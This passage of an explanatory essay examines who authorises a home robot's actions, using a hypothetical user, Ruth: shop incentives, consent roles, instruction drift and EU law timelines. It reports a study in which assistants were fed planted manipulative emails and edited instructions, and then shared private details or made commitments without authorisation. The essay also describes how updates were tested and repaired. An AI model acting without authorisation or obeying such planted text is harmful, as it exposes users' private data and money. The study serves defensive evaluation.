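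In all three, the customer still asks for the product or sets the rule. Panay's version would replace the rule with a forecast. The cart is the most valuable safeguard here, because a wrong guess wastes nothing until someone pays for the item.

### When the helper is also the shop

A light that Alexa wrongly turns off earns Amazon nothing, but a box of washing powder that it wrongly orders does. Suppose the shop that runs Ruth's robot makes £3 on each box. She sends back three in ten of the boxes she doesn't want, and each return costs the shop £4. On an unwanted box, the shop still makes

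0.7 × £3 − 0.3 × £4 = £0.90

on average. So it profits from every order, however unlikely she is to want it. Now suppose that having a box in time is worth £2 to Ruth and an unwanted one loses her £6. She would want the robot to order only when it is at least 75% sure.

If the shop had to collect and refund every unwanted box, it would lose £4 on each, and its own threshold would rise to about 57%. Easy refunds therefore compensate Ruth for mistakes and also give the shop a reason to make better forecasts.

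Amazon has an interest in what its assistant recommends, although none of this shows that it orders things people don't need. The assistant also has a lot of information to draw on. Amazon says that what people tell Alexa at home informs their shopping. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* describes Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, as Amazon's hub for advertising on connected devices, and criticises the company for switching customers over by default.

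Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an agent's work shouldn't also benefit from the approval. For Ruth, this means the shop shouldn't set the confidence threshold for purchases or decide whether a purchase counts as a success. She could also have the robot compare prices at other shops, or buy the robot from a company that doesn't sell groceries.

### Whose permission counts?

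Ferreira distinguishes several roles that people easily confuse. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The principal is the person the agent acts for. A delegator is anyone who gives it a task. Ownership and authority can belong to different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer.

In Ruth's flat, Ruth is the principal. Her daughter is a delegator when she asks the robot to make lunch, and the manufacturer has the owner's kind of power if it runs the software. The manufacturer may be able to unlock the robot's shopping function overnight, but this doesn't give the robot permission to shop. Paying for the robot doesn't make the daughter the principal either. Ruth's permission is what counts for her home, her money and information about her, and others can give it only if she or the law has authorised them.

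This division gets harder to maintain if Ruth becomes frail. She may still know what she wants but be too tired to read a weekly list, or be unable to reach the robot's off switch. A spoken "stop" should work from anywhere in the flat, and the robot should put the soup down safely before it stops. She could choose someone to go through the list with her. If she can no longer understand a permission, someone with legal authority may have to decide for her, but she should still be able to say stop, because refusing a spoonful of soup takes much less understanding than approving a grocery budget.

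A relative isn't necessarily neutral either. A daughter who expects to inherit Ruth's savings gains if the robot buys less, just as the shop gains if it buys more. She may also be anxious and prefer a robot that reports everything. Large purchases could require the agreement of two people, at least one of whom has nothing to gain, though this would be excessive for small purchases such as washing powder.

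Some of the people a robot perceives never agreed to be observed, and Ferreira notes that a principal can't consent on behalf of family members, visitors or bystanders. Ruth can let the robot record what she says, but she can't give it permission to record her neighbour talking about a divorce. The robot could stop recording when visitors arrive, but it would then have no record of the cup of tea that the neighbour made.

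### When the robot's instructions change

By June, the robot may apply a permission differently from how it did when Ruth gave it in March. Suppose she tires of questions about tea and says, "Don't keep asking me." A robot that adapts to her might learn to ask less about everything, including purchases. *SEABench* (2026) uses the term endogenous misalignment for problems like this, in which an agent's own updates make it misbehave under ordinary pressure from users, without an attacker.

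The Kicker team tested how much a change in instructions can make an agent more likely to act without authorisation. They gave an assistant ordinary inbox tasks, such as summarising messages, and included some emails that were written to get it to share information or make commitments. The inbox and outside services were artificial, and nothing could actually be sent. The team then edited the assistant's instructions in two ways. The milder edit encouraged it to accept reasonable offers and keep its reports short. The stronger one also pushed it to clear the inbox, share details that senders asked for and avoid further questions.

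With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, the assistant broke the rules in 21 of 140 test runs under the original instructions, 39 with the milder edit and 55 with the stronger one. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, the edits caused at most one violation. A robot's resistance to such edits may therefore depend a lot on its language model.

The team proposes testing an update before adopting it. Their procedure compares the new instructions with the current ones, repeats the failures to confirm them, and undoes parts of the change to find which one is responsible. It then tries a repair. If no version passes the checks on both safety and usefulness, the old instructions stay in place. Across three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt one of the edits, 12 for risk and 8 for insufficient usefulness.

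Repairing an update was less reliable than rejecting it. None of the 20 repairs that used ready-made clauses passed. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Luna, violations fell from 9 in 84 runs to none after a language model rewrote the instructions. In one case, an email claimed that Ruth's counterpart in the test had to forward a medical summary to get a reimbursement. The unrepaired assistant drafted a reply containing private health details in two of three runs, while the repaired one asked first. But a plain handwritten rule about who may authorise what worked just as well.

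That result is encouraging for Ruth, because a person can read a handwritten rule, and the robot can be built so that its learning can't change the rule. But the rule has to be broad. In tests with stronger attacks on Qwen3-14B, there were 56 violations in 84 runs with a rule that only banned sharing passwords and verification codes, compared with 58 without it.

The researchers wrote the risky edits themselves, so the experiment shows what such instructions do but not how often an assistant would learn them from its user. They also work on the product they tested, and another language model helped to judge the results. Even so, the problem isn't confined to Qwen3-14B, because GPT-5.6 Luna also broke the rules under the stronger edit until its instructions were repaired.

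### What the law requires of a home robot

If Ruth lived in Dublin, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act might seem the most relevant law. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and intervene, override or reverse it.

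These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

The Omnibus postponed the duties, and it also moved machinery, which includes many robots, to a different part of the AI Act. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which itself applies from 20 January 2027, so there is a gap of about a year and a half. EUROGIP notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply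 during the gap, and that manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. A manufacturer could indeed choose not to follow those standards, but it would still have to sell a safe machine.

Which rules cover a robot depends on what kind of product it is.

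| Robot | Main EU rules | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that fetches and carries, if it counts as machinery | Machinery Regulation | Not directly. Corresponding requirements are due by August 2028 |
| A care robot that counts as a medical device | Medical device rules and the AI Act | Yes, from August 2028, if its AI is high-risk |
| A robot that infers emotions from faces or voices | Product rules and the AI Act's list of sensitive uses | Probably, from December 2027 |
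| An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner | Rules for household electrical and radio equipment | Probably not |

The second row follows from what the Omnibus did not change. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE complains that makers of medical devices still face both sets of rules. The third row could matter for robots that look for frustration in a person's face. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that it recognises emotions, weren't postponed and have applied since August 2026.

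An international standard, ISO 13482, also covers personal care robots. Published in 2014, it applies to robots that do household tasks, physically support people or carry them, but not to medical devices. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, but it deals mainly with physical injury. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally.

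The machinery rules have a similar focus. They deal with whether the robot's arm stops before it hits Ruth, and the AI requirements the Commission has to add concern software with a safety function. A forecast that leads the robot to order washing powder or message her daughter has no safety function, so Ruth would have to rely on consumer and data protection law. She could get a refund for the powder or demand a copy of her data, but only after noticing that something was wrong.
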